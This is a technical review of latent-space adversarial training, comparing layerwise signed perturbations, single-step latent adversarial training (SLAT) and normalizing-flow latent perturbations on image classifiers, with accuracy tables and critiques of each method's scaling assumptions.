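In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) perturbed many layers of image classifiers with signed steps. While backpropagating the loss for one batch of images, their method stores the sign of the gradient at each block of layers. On the next batch, it adds epsilon times the stored signs to the same blocks' activations. This takes no extra gradient computation, but each image receives a perturbation computed for a different image. They argue that a gradient from another class pushes the activations towards an adversarial class. This is not obvious from the formula, because the stored sign raises the loss for the previous image's label and so points away from that image's class.

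The method adds the perturbation after batch normalisation, which standardises activations over a batch but usually then multiplies them by a learned scale, so they can still grow relative to the perturbation. The method also multiplies epsilon by the range of the gradients at each layer. If this description is literal, the scaling makes the perturbation even smaller relative to the activations. When the activations grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to match, the gradients shrink tenfold and so does the step, which makes the perturbation a hundred times smaller relative to the activations. Dividing epsilon by the range instead would make the step grow tenfold along with the activations.

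Accuracy on clean images improved anyway, from 91.5% to 94.1% for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and from 56.1% to 59.2% for AlexNet on ImageNet. A third network, VGG, reached 89.4% without perturbations, 89.5% with only the earliest layers perturbed, and 91.3% when the perturbations extended to the deepest layers. This agrees with Szegedy and colleagues' observation about higher layers.

They also tested VGG networks with input-space FGSM on CIFAR-10. The column headings are values of epsilon.

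| Perturbation in training | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 67.5% | 49.6% | 34.7% |
| FGSM on the input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| FGSM on hidden layers | 90.9% | 87.8% | 83.9% | 69.9% |
| Stored signs on hidden layers | 91.2% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 68.4% |

Training on hidden perturbations gives the best accuracy at perturbation strengths of 0 and 0.02, but training on input perturbations is better by at least seven points at 0.1. These are all FGSM results for networks trained on single-step examples, so some of the apparent robustness could come from catastrophic overfitting.

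Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's experiment on a small network suggests why the curves cross. They measured how strongly the network's output responds to changes in different input directions. Training on input-space FGSM weakened the response in every direction, including the strongest. Training on hidden-layer perturbations mainly weakened the response in directions where it was already small. This leaves the network more sensitive to an attack than input-space training does, but may preserve information it needs to classify clean images.

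### Several latent steps from one backward pass

Park and Lee designed single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT) to prevent catastrophic overfitting with almost no extra computation. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* describes its five steps for each batch.

1. Run the clean images through the network.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels. The gradient passes through every hidden layer on the way, so FGSM training already computes all the gradients that SLAT uses.
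3. At the input and at each chosen layer $k$, compute $\delta_k = \eta_k \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{h_k} J)$, where $h_k$ is the layer's activation vector and $\eta_k$ its step size.
4. Run the images again, adding $\delta_0$ to the pixels and each other $\delta_k$ to the activations at its layer.
5. Update the parameters to reduce the loss from this second run.

To first order, the effects of the perturbations on the loss add up:

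$$J_{\text{SLAT}} \approx J + \sum_k \eta_k \|\nabla_{h_k} J\|_1 .$$

Training on perturbed activations therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient at each chosen layer. Park and Lee argue that this penalty also makes the loss closer to linear, which would keep the FGSM step accurate. They approximate the matrix of second derivatives by $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient, so a small gradient implies small curvature.

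That approximation is poor in the cases that matter most. In the toy cat classifier, the true matrix is $p/(1-p)$ times $gg^\top$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This factor is 1.4 for the original image but 99 for an image classified with 99% confidence. The approximation also can't represent negative curvature, which occurs where FGSM overshoots. The measurements are better evidence. The loss of a network trained with SLAT was almost perfectly linear along the adversarial direction, while plain FGSM training produced a highly distorted loss surface.

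The main experiment trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. SLAT perturbed the input and two early hidden layers. The accuracies are for an input epsilon of 8 levels.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.5 |
| FGSM from a random start | 90.8% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 99.7 |
| SLAT | 85.9% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 104.6 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.9% | 48.9% | 46.2% | 297.9 |
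| PGD with seven steps | 84.9% | 51.6% | 48.7% | 383.2 |

SLAT took 4% longer than plain FGSM training. Training with the gradient-alignment penalty, GradAlign, took about three times as long as SLAT and was less than two points more robust. Adding the latent perturbations to random-start training raised its accuracy under PGD to 45.0%, so they prevented the collapse there too. These results are strong evidence that signed steps in hidden layers can stabilise single-step training, although N-FGSM also stabilises it using noise at the input alone.

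The perturbed layers have to include early ones to protect against PGD. When Park and Lee perturbed the input and only the two deeper groups of layers, accuracy under PGD was zero. With all four groups it was 47.3%, slightly higher than with the two early groups, but accuracy on clean images fell to 81.4%. Deep perturbations may still improve clean accuracy in some networks, as in the VGG experiment.

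The formula allows a different step size at each layer, but the experiments use 8/255 at every layer, regardless of the scale of the activations. SLAT produced much smaller gradients than the other methods, especially at the hidden layers, but activation growth alone would also shrink a layer's gradient. Growth can't explain the robustness, because if the activations had become so large that the latent steps no longer mattered, SLAT would have amounted to plain FGSM training and should have collapsed. Comparing activation sizes before and after training would show how much of the gradient reduction comes from growth.

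### Perturbed codes decoded into training images

In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) perturbed an image's latent representation in a separate generative model, decoded it into a new image and trained a classifier on the result. The generative model is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps each image to a latent vector and back without loss. The decoded image is therefore identical to the original when epsilon is zero, unlike with an autoencoder.

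For an L-infinity limit, PGD takes signed steps on the latent vector. The Fashion-MNIST experiments used ten steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.05. Training with these perturbations improved accuracy at every training-set size tested, though the gain shrank as the set grew. The main CIFAR-10 results use three L2 steps with a limit of 1.

| Training | 5% of CIFAR-10 | All of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotations | 64.1% | 95.2% |
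| Random latent noise | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial latent perturbation | 80.4% | 96.6% |

With the full training set, random noise gives most of the benefit. The adversarial direction matters much more when data are scarce.

The flow's latent space has 3,072 coordinates, as many as the image, and roughly a standard normal distribution. The reported settings imply that the random noise has a Euclidean length of about 10, ten times the limit on the adversarial perturbations, yet the two change the decoded images by similar amounts (4.18 and 4.61 in L2). The adversarial perturbations apparently follow directions that the decoder amplifies.

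The adversarial latent attack reduced accuracy to 58.8% for the ordinarily trained classifier, 76.4% for the one trained on these perturbations, and 36.2% for the one trained on pixel-space PGD examples. Yüksel and colleagues therefore found that the PGD-trained classifier was less robust to latent changes than the undefended one, which goes further than the lack of correlation that Buzhinsky and colleagues reported. However, the pixel-space attack was much smaller than the latent one, changing images by only 1.13 in L2.

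### Latent adversarial training since 2025

Recent work on training with hidden perturbations is largely about language models, where searching over discrete tokens is slow. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation this training requires for language models used as classifiers. They estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of that computation. They compute the perturbation on a pruned copy of the model and train only a small add-on to the full model, which saves 29.6% on average but loses some robustness. By the same estimate, taking one step instead of eight would save about 58%, which is a good reason to test whether a single signed step is enough.

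Other recent studies also take several steps and limit the perturbation's L2 norm. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps with a limit of 6 at the embedding and three later layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight steps with a limit of 2 at four depths. It applies the same limit to three language models, although their activations may differ in scale.

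*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses a single perturbation for each training example, but in a random direction that requires no gradient. None of these four methods takes a single signed gradient step, so SLAT is the clearest case of latent-space FGSM in training.

### A signed latent step as a test

Training experiments mostly measure accuracy on clean or attacked images and seldom measure the robustness of the hidden layers. In one exception, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa took a small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and compared input-space FGSM with adding their stored gradient signs at all the intermediate layers.

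| Epsilon | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the input | 92.4% | 53.3% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| Stored signs at the hidden layers | 92.4% | 48.6% | 21.7% | 14.8% | 14.2% |

They conclude that perturbing the hidden layers is the stronger attack. However, they compare several perturbations with one, and the same nominal epsilon means something different at each layer. The stored signs had almost no effect when applied to the input alone. In a separate visualisation with a VGG network, two classes stayed clearly separated under random perturbations but not under the stored signs at the same strength, so the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size.

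A network's score on this kind of latent test could rise after training just because its activations grew. Even if a deep layer did become more robust, the model might still be vulnerable to altered images, since the accuracy of the SLAT network trained with only deep latent perturbations fell to zero under PGD. Park and Lee don't report how that network performs under latent attacks, which would show whether its deep layers had become robust.

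Their networks would be good for testing whether latent-space FGSM predicts anything about input attacks. An evaluator could save each network at several points in training, then run FGSM and PGD at each hidden layer, with steps measured in standard deviations, and PGD on the images. If latent robustness fell shortly before input robustness collapsed, a latent sweep could provide a warning during training using little compute. If latent robustness stayed high through the collapse, the sweep would be a poor substitute for attacking the input.
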